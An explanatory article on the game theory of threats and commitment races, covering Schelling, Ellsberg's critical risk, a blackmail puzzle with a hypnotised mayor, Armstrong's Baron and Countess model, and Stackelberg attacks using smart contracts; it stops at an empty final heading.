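# Committing to ignore threats, and what happens when both sides try to commit first

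## Threats, commitments and the order of moves

In game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, a threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. Blackmail is the clearest example, and strike threats, ransom demands and nuclear deterrence often follow the same pattern. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat hurts the threatener and comes too late to change the refusal. A target who sees this has little reason to comply.

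Threateners get around the difficulty by making a commitment, a step that removes one's own later options or makes them too unattractive to choose. Targets can commit too. If a target makes a refusal commitment, binding himself not to give in whatever happens, the threatener has nothing to gain by threatening. Each side may therefore want to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, which is called a commitment race.

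Thomas Schelling, an American who received the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, shaped much of the subject in the 1950s. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he repeatedly saw it used.

### Why a costly threat fails by itself

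*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, gives a small example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Game theorists analyze a game like this by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working back. Once Bob has refused, Alice keeps $9,500 if she presses the button and $10,000 if she doesn't, so she won't press it. Bob can work this out too, so he refuses and loses nothing.

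Nash equilibrium, the usual tool for predicting how a game will end, allows more than one outcome here. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which each plan is the best available to that player given the others' plans. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason for using it. If everyone believed a prediction without this property, at least one player would prefer to do something else, so they could not all accept the prediction. In one equilibrium, Bob refuses and Alice leaves the button alone. In another, Alice plans to press the button if Bob refuses, and Bob pays. Bob does better to pay because he loses $1,000 instead of $10,000, and Alice can't gain by changing her plan because she never has to act on it.

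Subgame perfection, a stricter standard that the German economist Reinhard Selten introduced in the 1960s, rules out the second prediction. It requires each plan to be the best from every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach. Alice's plan fails this test because, after a refusal, pressing the button costs her $500 and gains her nothing. A threat is credible if it passes the test. According to Myerson, Schelling's work on commitment led Selten and others to think about such problems, which the game theory of the 1950s had mostly assumed away.

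Alice can make her threat credible by changing what she stands to lose. Suppose she first deposits $1,000 with a third party, who will keep it if Bob refuses to pay and she then doesn't press the button. If Bob refuses, pressing costs her $500 and not pressing costs her $1,000, so she would press. Bob knows this, so he pays. Alice gets his $1,000 and her deposit back without pressing the button. Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* that threateners have this incentive to bind themselves because they gain from the threat, not from carrying it out. Alice's commitment has to depend on Bob's choice. If she committed to pressing the button whatever he did, he would have no reason to pay.

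Suppose instead that Bob acts before Alice has committed to anything. He makes it impossible for himself to send the money, and Alice knows this. Committing to a threat would now leave her with at most $9,500, compared with $10,000 if she does nothing, so she no longer has a reason to threaten him. Schelling collected everyday examples of this defence: time locks on bank vaults, trucks with signs stating that the driver cannot control the alarm, and numbered traffic tickets that a police officer fills in before speaking to the motorist, so that no threat from the motorist can make the ticket disappear.

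The defence depends on timing. If Alice's deposit had been in place first and Bob had known about it, he would have bound himself to lose $10,000 to save $1,000. Schelling therefore advised targets to show their obstinacy before the threatener commits, since it does no good afterwards.

### Chicken

Alice and Bob have different roles, which makes it hard to separate the advantage of committing first from the advantage of holding the button. In the game of Chicken, both players have the same role. Two drivers head towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, the other wins. If neither swerves, they crash. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

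| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If the other driver swerves, going straight yields 4 and swerving yields 3. If the other driver goes straight, swerving yields 1 and going straight yields 0. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random: A goes straight and B swerves, or the reverse. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 4 instead of 3 by going straight.

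The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver chooses at random. If B goes straight with probability p, swerving gives A an expected payoff of 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p, and going straight gives A 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p. A is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at p = 1/2. The same calculation holds for B, so each driver goes straight half the time and expects a payoff of 2, and they crash in a quarter of games.

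The 25% figure depends on the payoffs in this version of Chicken, and collisions are more frequent when they cause smaller losses. Slantchev's lecture notes on international crises, *National Security Strategy* (2014), use a similar game in which winning is worth 1, backing down −1, the status quo 0 and disaster −5. In its mixed equilibrium, each side escalates with probability 1/5, and disaster follows in 4% of cases. In Myerson's example, two people decide whether to claim an asset worth 99 to whoever gets it, and each loses only 1 if they fight. Each claims with probability 0.99, they fight about 98% of the time, and both expect a payoff of zero, the same as either would get by standing aside.

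The payoffs alone don't determine which pure equilibrium the players will reach, but custom can, according to Myerson. If both players already regard the asset as belonging to one of them, each expects the owner to claim it and the other to defer, and neither gains by doing anything else. Schelling used the term "focal point" for anything that leads players to expect the same equilibrium in this way.

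Commitment can settle the matter without any custom. In the standard illustration, set out in the short teaching text *Strategic moves and commitment*, driver A pulls the steering wheel out of the car and throws it from the window in full view of driver B. A can now only go straight. B is still a flexible player, one who has not committed and who responds in his own interest to what he learns. He swerves, because swerving gives him 1 and crashing gives him 0. By giving up the option to swerve, A gets 4 instead of the 2 expected in the mixed equilibrium.

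Schelling observed that committing first is a kind of first move. If the drivers chose in turn and B saw A's choice, A would go straight and B would swerve. A has a first-mover advantage because B has to adapt to A's choice. Slantchev considers a case in which one side can burn its bridges before the crisis begins, and finds that it should. Its payoff is 1 if it does, compared with −0.2 in the mixed equilibrium. The result doesn't depend on the mixed equilibrium being the right forecast, because burning its bridges is better for that side than the pure equilibrium in which it backs down and no worse than the one in which it wins.

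### What makes a commitment work

Unlike most promises, throwing away the steering wheel cannot be undone, and the other driver sees it happen. Schelling argued that commitments in general must be irrevocable, and that the other side must know of them in time to act on that knowledge. A driver who removes the wheel in secret gains nothing and may well be killed. The Soviet doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which would retaliate automatically, has the same fault because nobody has told the Americans that it exists.

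Schelling's example of buying a house shows how hard the first condition can be to meet. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. Saying "I will pay only $16,000" achieves little, because the buyer would obviously pay more rather than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that otherwise he will sell at $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. Because the third party can be paid to cancel it, the bet is not really irrevocable. Schelling thought it would hold better if the third party were hard to reach, or if the buyer had made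 bets with a great many people.

Reputation is a more common device. A union that bargains with many employers can argue that a concession to one would weaken it with all the rest, while an employer with a single plant cannot. Governments and firms also hand decisions to agents who are unable or unwilling to give way. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist because it has future claims to think of. Breaking a threat into small steps can make it credible when the full threat is too drastic to believe. A donor country may never cut off all aid over a misuse of funds, but it can plausibly cut a little each time, and a few such cuts make the next warning easier to believe.

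All these devices are meant to leave the other side with what lawyers call the last clear chance, the final opportunity to prevent an accident. They are also unreliable. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. He concluded that in practice one mostly has to find out who can commit, how, and whether the other side will recognise the commitment.

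### How likely punishment must seem

Since real commitments are uncertain, a target seldom knows whether punishment will follow a refusal. Daniel Ellsberg, an American analyst of nuclear strategy, asked how likely punishment has to seem before the target complies in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture later published by the RAND Corporation (Ellsberg 1968). In his model, the target resists or complies, and the threatener then punishes or accepts the result.

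One of Ellsberg's cases was a bank robbery in New York in December 1958, which Casselman retells in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. An elderly woman passed a teller a note claiming that the glass in front of her held acid and that two accomplices were in the building. The teller handed over $3,420. He could not know whether she would have thrown anything, but complying could make sense without that certainty. In Casselman's illustrative numbers for such a choice, the victim loses 20 by complying, 0 by refusing if nothing happens, and 100 by refusing if the threatener punishes him. If the probability of punishment is p, the average loss from refusing is 100p, so complying is better when p is above 1/5.

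Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. When an unpunished refusal costs nothing, the critical risk is the loss from complying divided by the loss from punishment. For Bob it is $1,000 divided by $10,000, or 10%. This weakens the earlier conclusion that he can safely ignore Alice. By backward induction, she will not press the button if she is rational and has described her costs truthfully. But if he thinks there is even an 11% chance that she is spiteful, confused or secretly committed, he should pay.

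Binding oneself irrevocably is therefore only one of a threatener's options. Ellsberg listed it with three others: putting up a forfeit (as Alice did with her deposit), making the victim unsure what the rational course would be, and being or appearing irrational (his example was Hitler). The threatener can also lower the threshold by asking for less or threatening something worse, but Schelling noted that a punishment can be so extreme that the target stops believing the threat.

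Eleven years later, in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg (1970) used the same idea to explain why American pressure had worked on the Soviet Union over its missiles in Cuba in 1962 but failed against North Vietnam in 1964 and 1965. He argued that the Soviet leaders could comply without endangering their regime. North Vietnam's critical risk seemed much higher and the risk it perceived much lower, and Washington could do little to change either. The explanation is plausible, but Ellsberg offered it after he knew both outcomes, and nobody can measure the two risks independently. He had conceded something close to this in 1959, when he concluded that successful blackmail is an art because the payoffs and risks are matters of subjective judgement.

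The critical risk also shows how strong a commitment to refuse has to be. Suppose that Casselman's victim, before receiving any threat, arranges to suffer a penalty of 90 if he ever complies. He would then lose 110 by complying, against 100 from certain punishment, so the critical risk rises above 1 and no threat of that size can make him comply, however credible it is. A penalty of only 50 would raise the critical risk to 0.7, and he would still comply if the threatener could make punishment seem nearly certain.

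In every success described so far, one side commits while the other is still flexible. The driver without a steering wheel wins because the other driver sees this and can still turn, and Bob's refusal protects him because Alice can still decide that threatening him is not worth $500. But the other side may already have chosen to give up its flexibility, and Slantchev warns that giving up the initiative then leads straight to disaster. What happens if the second driver has thrown away his steering wheel too, or if Alice bound herself beforehand to threaten and punish Bob even when she knows that he cannot pay?

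## The blackmailer who commits to ignore a refusal

A puzzle posted on an online forum puts a crime boss in Alice's position. A newly elected mayor has dark secrets, and many people already plan to blackmail her. Before they can start, she livestreams a hypnotist implanting the suggestion that she will never give in to blackmail. Nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion, so the would-be blackmailers give up. Soon every new mayor does the same on the first day in office. The next candidate also has a past to hide and expects to be safe. On the evening of her election, the local crime boss sends her a video of his own hypnosis session, which commits him to blackmailing the new mayor even if she has been hypnotized to refuse.

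The mayor's hypnosis is a refusal commitment, and the boss's is a counter-commitment that binds him to threaten and punish even a target who has committed to refuse. The puzzle requires both hypnotic suggestions to be unbreakable. Pruss (2015) explains that an ordinary policy of refusing isn't enough, because the target can drop it after the blackmailer makes his threat. Dropping it is then in her interest, so she is open to blackmail again.

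### Who learns of whose commitment

If the boss blackmails the mayor and she gives in, she loses 10 and he gains 20. If she refuses, she loses 100 and he loses 1. Without blackmail, both get 0. These payoffs assume that the boss carries out his threat if she refuses, so the mayor can't hope, as Bob could, that he will back down. If neither has committed, he blackmails her and she gives in, because losing 10 is better than losing 100.

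If the mayor commits first and the boss sees this before he has committed himself, he would lose 1 by blackmailing her, so he leaves her alone and both get 0. If the boss commits first and the mayor sees his video before her own appointment with the hypnotist, she would lose 100 by keeping the appointment. She cancels it and pays, so she loses 10 and the boss gains 20.

The situation changes if the mayor and the boss must each decide without knowing what the other has done. The first number in each cell is the mayor's payoff and the second is the boss's.

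| | Boss stays flexible | Boss counter-commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Mayor commits to refuse** | 0, 0 | −100, −1 |
| **Mayor stays flexible** | −10, 20 | −10, 20 |

If the mayor has committed, the boss gets −1 with a counter-commitment and 0 without one. If she hasn't, he gets 20 either way, since a flexible mayor pays any blackmailer. Game theorists call the counter-commitment weakly dominated, because going without it never does worse and sometimes does better. It can help the boss only if the mayor learns of it before she commits and cancels the appointment as a result.

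The mayor has a harder decision. If she thinks there is a probability q that the boss has counter-committed, committing gives her an expected payoff of −100q, and staying flexible gives her −10. She should therefore commit only if q is below 10%, which is Ellsberg's critical risk again. Commitment becomes more attractive to her as the boss demands more. If giving in gave her −50, she should commit at any q below 50%.

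When each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, there are two equilibrium outcomes. In one, the mayor commits, the boss doesn't, and there is no blackmail. In the other, the boss counter-commits with a probability of at least 10%, and the mayor, who expects this, stays flexible and pays. The second outcome is fragile because the boss gains nothing from counter-committing if she was going to pay anyway, and loses 1 if he has misjudged her. The two could also end up in the disaster in the top right cell if each expected the other to hold back, although it isn't an equilibrium.

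But a loss of 1 is small compared with a prize of 20. Suppose the mayor will undergo hypnosis unless she sees the boss's video first, and the video reaches her in time with probability r. The boss expects 20r − (1 − r) if he counter-commits and 0 if he holds back, so he gains by counter-committing whenever r is above 1/21, or about 5%. Above that level, the peaceful outcome is no longer an equilibrium. The mayor's protection against a counter-commitment therefore depends on almost complete secrecy between them, or on the boss having more to lose. If he lost 20 instead of 1 by exposing her, he would need r to be above 50%.

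Schelling described counter-commitment long before the forum puzzle. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a man with a gun and six bullets holding up twenty people. They can defeat him by visibly committing to rush him and promising to spare his life. He can deter them by visibly committing to shoot regardless of any threat they might make later. Schelling thought that when both sides can commit, whoever commits first wins, and he treated ties as a special case. He also noted that the possibility of both sides committing at once is itself a reason not to commit. The mayor's 10% limit quantifies this for one side.

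### Ignoring the commitment to ignore

The mayor's hypnotist could respond by adding a suggestion that she refuse even blackmailers who have bound themselves to ignore refusals. The boss could then bind himself to ignore that suggestion, and both sides could keep adding commitments in this way.

The extra layers of commitment don't settle who wins because they add no new actions. A mayor who will never give in already refuses a boss who has committed to ignoring her refusal, and a boss who will blackmail any mayor already disregards every layer of her commitment. If both have bound themselves in this way, she loses 100 and he loses 1, however many layers each has. If one of them learns of the other's commitment while still flexible, that person gives way.

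Each side can also try to commit earlier than the other. Candidates could visit the hypnotist before the election, and the boss could record his video before the campaign. Anyone who might one day run for mayor could resolve never to open a video from a crime boss. Each of these steps helps only if the other side hasn't already taken an earlier one. Committing years ahead also has a drawback, because people know little at that point about the threats they will face.

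### The Baron and the Countess

*The Blackmail Equation* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a model that addresses what would put one side in a position to commit while the other has to adapt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, had presented the model at a workshop. Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair, and each loses 100 if it comes out. The Countess can pay the Baron 10 to keep quiet. He chooses one of four tactics, each a rule that fixes what he does if she pays and what he does if she doesn't. The first number in each cell is his payoff and the second is hers.

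| Baron's tactic | She pays | She doesn't pay | Her better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail: reveal only if she pays | −90, −110 | 0, 0 | Don't pay |
| Blabbermouth: always reveal | −90, −110 | −100, −100 | Don't pay |
| Not-a-word: never reveal | 10, −10 | 0, 0 | Don't pay |
| Blackmail: reveal only if she doesn't pay | 10, −10 | −100, −100 | Pay |

For each tactic, the Baron supposes that the Countess already knows he has adopted it and works out which choice is better for her. Blackmail is the only tactic that gives him more than 0, so he adopts it and she pays. It doesn't matter how much revelation would harm him, because he never has to reveal anything. Armstrong remarks that the Baron could also threaten to burn down his own palace if she refused, and the result would be the same.

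The amount the Baron would lose by punishing the Countess matters again if she might already have committed to refuse. Suppose she will refuse unless she learns of the Baron's commitment in time. If he commits, he gains 10 if she learns in time and loses 100 if she doesn't, so committing is worth it only if the chance that she learns in time is above 100/110, or about 91%. A 5% chance was enough for the crime boss, so targets should worry more about counter-commitments from people who lose little by punishing them.

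Armstrong restated the model with two computer programs that have exchanged source code. The Countess's program takes the Baron's tactic as fixed and chooses only whether to pay. The Baron's program confirms that hers works this way, then chooses a rule for responding to her. Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage".

The Baron and the Countess can't both hold this position over each other. To hold it over him, she would have to choose a rule, such as refusing if he adopts blackmail, in order to influence which tactic he picks, and he would have to treat that rule as fixed. But the Baron's own position requires her to treat his tactic as fixed, which she isn't doing if she is trying to influence it. If each believed that the other had accepted their choice as fixed, both would be wrong.

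This argument rules out two winners but doesn't show which side gets the position. Yudkowsky objected to an earlier version of the post on this point. He wrote in the comments that the model shows that someone can blackmail a Countess built in a particular way, but that she could simply refuse to pay, whatever the Baron does. He thought the most likely resolution was that rational agents would respond to offers but not to threats. Someone pointed out in reply that nobody yet had a procedure that reliably did this. Armstrong acknowledged that his two programs work properly with each other but can do badly, or run forever, against other opponents.

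The Countess's brother, the Archduke, can rescue her if he has the same advantage over the Baron that the Baron has over her. He commits to shooting the Baron if the Baron adopts blackmail or blabbermouth, and to leaving him alone otherwise. The Baron has to take this commitment as given, so he keeps quiet. The result depends on the order in which the three take each other's choices as settled, and that order need not be chronological between agents who can predict one another.

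### Whether a strategy has a date

A commenter under Armstrong's post gave the simple answer that whoever precommits first wins. If the Baron publicly commits first, the Countess gains nothing by committing to refuse afterwards, because she already expects him to carry out the threat. If she publicly commits first, he won't threaten her, so if he does threaten her, she can't have committed beforehand.

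Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there is no "first" in precommitting. An agent's source code already fixes what the agent will do in every situation, including situations it has never considered. When the Countess decides today that she will refuse, she discovers something that was already true of her. She can choose when to tell the Baron, but there is no moment at which she adopts the strategy.

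Others answered that people and programs change. Someone who lacks the nerve to follow a strategy may find that nerve five minutes later, and a program can rewrite its own code. To commit "first," one side need only make the other learn of its commitment before the other can commit. By the end, the two camps agreed that timing doesn't matter for a strategy general enough to cover cases the agent hasn't thought of, but does matter for a specific resolution such as refusing to pay Baron Chastity, which the Countess can make only once she sees the danger coming. Nesov accepted that the ordinary idea of precommitment is useful for humans.

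His point is sound for agents with fixed programs, but it doesn't mean that either side wins. If the Countess's code has always refused and the Baron's has always punished refusal, neither committed first and both lose 100. In the mayor's case one side can act first, because a session with a hypnotist takes place on a particular day, and the boss wins by getting his video to her before it.

One participant suggested that a rational agent doesn't need a hypnotist. Whenever she wishes she had committed earlier, she should act as if she had. The Baron reads this policy in her code, sees that a threat would fail, and doesn't make one. This works if he is still deciding when he reads it. But he can follow the same policy and act as if he had counter-committed long ago. The suggestion removes the need for a commitment device but doesn't resolve the conflict between the two policies.

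A more promising proposal made the refusal depend on how the blackmailer came to be the way he is. The Countess would give in to someone who would threaten her even if she were committed to refuse, provided that nobody had deliberately made him that way. She would refuse anyone who had turned himself into such a person to defeat refusals. Applied to the mayor, this means she might pay an incorrigible gossip but never a boss who hired a hypnotist for the purpose. A boss who knows her rule gains nothing by counter-committing. The rule is hard to apply because she has to know how the blackmailer acquired his disposition, and he has a reason to pose as a natural fanatic. If he has counter-committed anyway, she loses the full 100 by following the rule.

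### Programs that read each other

A forum user answering the mayor puzzle also replaced the two characters with computer programs. The user considered the original story incomplete rather than paradoxical, because the boss's program always blackmails but the story doesn't specify how the mayor's program responds. Different responses lead to different results.

| Boss's program | Mayor's program | Result |
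|---|---|---|
| Blackmail only if the mayor would then pay | Refuse if the boss runs exactly that program | No blackmail |
| Always blackmail | Refuse if the boss runs the conditional program above; otherwise pay | The mayor pays |
| Always blackmail | Always refuse | The boss exposes the mayor |
| Run the mayor's program; blackmail only if she would then pay | Run the boss's program; refuse only if he would then hold back; otherwise pay | Neither program halts |

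In the first row, each program's output depends on the other program. The mayor's program recognises the boss's conditional rule and refuses to pay, so the rule leads him not to blackmail her. In the second row, the boss blackmails the mayor no matter what her program does, and she pays. Her success in the first row is fragile because her program checks for one exact piece of code. If she runs the fuller version from the second row, the boss can write the same conditional rule differently, and her program will not recognise it and will pay him.

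In the last pair, the boss's program has to run the mayor's before it can answer, and the mayor's has to run the boss's first, so each simulation starts another inside it without end. Armstrong's Baron avoids this by giving the Countess's program his tactic as a settled fact, so her program doesn't need to run his. Her willingness to accept the tactic as given stops the loop, but it is also why she ends up paying.

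Real programs would have time limits, so much would depend on what each one does when its time runs out. Suppose the boss's program stops early and blackmails by default. If the mayor's program runs longer, it can detect this and will pay. If instead the mayor's program stops early and refuses by default, the boss's program can detect that and will not blackmail. The program that stops first therefore has the advantage. But if both stop early, the boss blackmails and the mayor refuses, which is the result in the third row.

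The same user argued that a commitment to blackmail and a commitment to refuse have the same logical form, because it is arbitrary which output stands for which action. Any purely logical proof that refusers always win could therefore become a proof that blackmailers always win. This is a good reason to doubt that either side has a general way to win, but the argument leaves out the payoffs, which are far from symmetrical. In a clash, the mayor loses a hundred times as much as the boss. The user guessed, with less confidence, that very advanced agents would stop simulating each other and settle on a compromise, but could not say what it would be when only one of them can threaten the other.

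### Making the threat impossible to deliver

A counter-commitment works by changing what the target decides, so the target has to hear of it. Schelling noted that people may therefore deter a threat by making themselves unavailable for messages or destroying the channel it would come through, even when their purpose is obvious. A racketeer can't sell protection to someone he never finds at home, and a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't contact the victim's family. Schelling suggested a law, which he said was perhaps impractical, that would confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred.

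He took another example from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo, governing in place of the Duke, has condemned a man to death and has no reason to torture him as well. Then the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life. Angelo finds her attractive and proposes a dishonourable bargain, and when she declines, he threatens to have her brother tortured unless she submits. Her visit made torture useful to Angelo, because he now had someone to threaten with it. She would have been safe from the threat if she had never made herself known to him, or if she could have disappeared into a crowd before he made it.

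The defence works only if the threatener knows that his message can't arrive. If he wrongly believes that it can, he may commit, hear nothing, and carry out a punishment that leaves both sides worse off. Schelling therefore advised that soldiers facing a riot should show that no threats are getting through to them. They should keep moving, avoid eye contact and not blush at the jeers. Like a show of obstinacy, the defence must also be in place before the threatener commits.

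The mayor could use this defence by refusing all messages between her election and her appointment with the hypnotist. If the boss knows in advance that she will do this, he knows his video cannot reach her in time, so he can only lose 1 by making a counter-commitment. But if he has already undergone his hypnosis, refusing messages makes matters worse, because she will miss the warning that would have led her to cancel the appointment.

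The boss can also arrange not to hear about her commitment. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a forum review of the book, illustrates this with two people who parachute into unfamiliar mountains and have to find each other. One reports by radio that his receiver has failed, gives his position and waits on a hill. The other hikes for two days to reach him, and learns after they have split the prize that the first parachutist broke the receiver on purpose. One commenter doubted that the trick would work in real life, where the saboteur might break the transmitter too, or describe his hill so poorly that the other person climbs a similar one miles away. Another noted that if both parachutists know the trick, they are playing Chicken. In the mixed equilibrium each breaks his receiver with some probability, so sometimes both wait on separate hills and neither walks.

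## Contracts that respond to each other's commitments

Every new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each nuclear missile submarine, with orders to follow if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Retaliation would come too late to save the country, but an enemy who thinks it possible has a reason not to attack.

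Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, imagine a version without the secrecy. Spies tell the incoming prime minister that the enemy will know exactly what she writes and has already ordered its submarines to strike if she orders retaliation. If she orders it, both countries are destroyed, but if she forbids it, Britain has no deterrent. The enemy has made the same move as the crime boss in the mayor puzzle, using submarine orders instead of hypnosis.

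The advantage shifts to Britain if it commits first. The prime minister can announce that Britain will order no retaliation if its enemies also order none, and that otherwise it will attack at once. The enemies' best response is to comply, so all the submarine crews can go home.

Landis and Schwartzbach call such orders absolute commitments, meaning that nobody can revoke them and they can depend on other players' commitments. People can rarely make them. Smart contracts come much closer to absolute commitments. They are programs stored on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. A contract can hold money, its author can't change it after deploying it, and anyone can read it, including the author of another contract. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models games in which players can use contracts like these.

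### A coin and a nuclear threat

Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the model with a small game. One player owns a coin, which she can keep or give to a second player. If she keeps it, he can trigger nuclear annihilation. If she gives him the coin, he gets 1 and she gets 0, and the payoffs are reversed if she keeps it and he does nothing. Annihilation is infinitely bad for both. Without commitments he would never trigger it, so she keeps the coin, just as Bob could refuse Alice.

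Suppose the threatener deploys the first contract, which automatically triggers annihilation unless he receives the coin. The owner can still deploy a contract that locks the coin away for good, but doing so would now kill them both, so she hands it over.

If the owner deploys the first contract, she can lock the coin away whatever he does. He reads her contract and sees that a contract to punish her would destroy him and gain him nothing, so she keeps the coin.

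### Commitments as cuts in the game tree

A contract can contain any code, but the other players only need to know which moves it rules out. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach therefore treat a contract as a cut, which removes some of a player's branches from the tree of possible moves. A cut must leave the player at least one move at every decision, and it must remove the same moves in situations the player can't tell apart. To find the best cut, one adds a decision at the start of the game with a branch for every possible cut, then solves the larger game by backward induction. The threatener in the coin game has three possible cuts. If he keeps both moves or removes only annihilation, the owner keeps the coin. If he removes the option of doing nothing, she gives it to him.

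When both players can commit, the first player's cut can depend on the second player's. The threatener can adopt the rule "I will punish you for keeping the coin, even if you have locked it away," and the owner chooses her cut knowing this rule. The threatener chooses before her and also responds to her choice, as the Baron did with the Countess.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy before the follower chooses one. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who modelled a dominant firm and its rival in 1934. In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that one contract gives the same result as a Stackelberg game, and that two contracts, one for each of two players, give the same result as a reverse Stackelberg game.

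The enlarged tree grows exponentially with the size of the game, so they devised a shortcut. Their algorithm finds the inducible region, the set of outcomes that the first committer can bring about. It relies on an operation called "threaten":

threaten(A, B) = the outcomes in A for which B contains an outcome that is worse for the second committer.

The first committer can obtain any of these outcomes by making the worse one the alternative. The algorithm starts at the ends of the tree and works back, using one rule for each player's decisions:

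- At the first committer's decisions, he can induce whatever he could induce on either branch, plus any outcome further down that he can obtain by threatening with one of those.
- At the second committer's decisions, an outcome on one branch stays in the set only if the other branch has an inducible outcome that is worse for her.

When the threatener commits first in the coin game, he can induce either annihilation or restraint after the owner has kept the coin, because that decision is his. The earlier decision, whether to keep the coin or give it up, is hers. He can induce her to give it up, because annihilation, on the other branch, is worse for her. He can also induce her to keep it safely, because giving it up is worse for her. He cannot induce annihilation in the game as a whole, because nothing on the other branch is worse for her. Of the two outcomes he can induce, he prefers getting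 the coin, so she gives it up.

If the owner commits first, the threatener commits second. At his decision, restraint stays in the set of outcomes because annihilation is worse for him, and annihilation drops out. The owner makes the opening decision, so she can induce either remaining outcome.

| | Threatener commits first | Owner commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Inducible after she keeps the coin | Restraint, annihilation | Restraint |
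| Inducible from the start | She gives it up, she keeps it safely | She gives it up, she keeps it safely |
| First committer's choice | She gives it up | She keeps it safely |

The final set is the same in both columns, and the order decides only who chooses from it.

A fixed order also prevents the endless loop between the mayor's and the boss's programs. A contract doesn't need to work out what another contract would do, either. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that it can require the other player to deploy one exact contract and treat anything else as a refusal. The boss could evade the mayor's program by rewriting his own, but rewriting doesn't help a player who has to match a required contract exactly.

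### How hard it is to find the best commitment

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that their algorithm is fast when two players have contracts and everyone can see all earlier moves. Its running time grows roughly with the number of points in the tree multiplied by the number of endings. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same whatever the order of the commitments. The coin game is not resilient in this sense. For two players with full information, one can check whether a game is resilient by running the algorithm once for each order.

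Outside this case the problem becomes hard. With hidden moves, even a single contract in a three-player game makes it NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows how to solve it quickly in every case. The proof turns a logical circuit into a game. The committing player's cuts set the circuit's inputs to true or false, and she can win only if some setting makes the output true. A fast way to find her best commitment would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether any such circuit can output true. If the number of contracts is unlimited, the problem is at least as hard even when nothing is hidden. For three contracts with nothing hidden, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach conjectured that it is NP-complete but did not prove it.

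These are worst-case results. They make a fast general test for resilience unlikely, but someone could still spot a good threat in a particular game.

### Attacks on escrow and auctions

Escrow contracts hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two of them and found that only one is resilient.

Aditya Asgaonkar and Bhaskar Krishnamachari designed the first, for digital goods. The seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the item with the fingerprint, and whoever was at fault loses their deposit. Suppose the item is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and each deposit is $20. An honest sale leaves the buyer $40 better off. But if the seller commits first, he can threaten to send the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing a correct delivery.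 She complies, because she would still be $20 better off after losing her deposit, whereas refusing would gain her nothing.

The seller gains nothing from this, because he receives $60 either way. The result therefore assumes that players will harm others when they lose nothing by it. The attack also works only if the buyer can commit, because the seller has to be able to demand a commitment from her. If the seller alone could commit, he would have to send the item before she decided whether to dispute it, and she would accept a correct delivery.

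Schwartzbach had proposed the second mechanism himself in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020). A fallible outside arbiter settles disputes that the seller contests. A false dispute could therefore cost the seller money, so he no longer wants to provoke one. Whichever side commits first, the best outcome it can induce for itself is the honest sale, provided that the deposits are neither too small nor too large. If the arbiter errs 10% of the time, the deposits can range from a ninth of the price to nine times the price.

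*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies auctions in which an attacker has more to gain. In its example, scaled up to dollars, there are two identical items and three buyers, who value an item at $25, $50 and $75 and know each other's values. Normally the two higher buyers each win by bidding just over $25. Suppose the $25 buyer commits first to bidding almost nothing if the others commit to bidding even less, and just over $50 if they don't. If he carried out this threat, he would pay $50 for an item worth $25 to him.

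If the others comply, he gets one item almost free and they draw lots for the second. The $50 buyer then expects $25 on average, compared with nothing if she defies him, and the $75 buyer expects $37.50, compared with $25. So both comply, and the auctioneer loses nearly all of the usual $50. The $75 buyer could also attack by committing first, but the $50 buyer couldn't, because her strongest threat is to bid just over $25, which she would do anyway.

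### Why a last commitment cannot undo an attack

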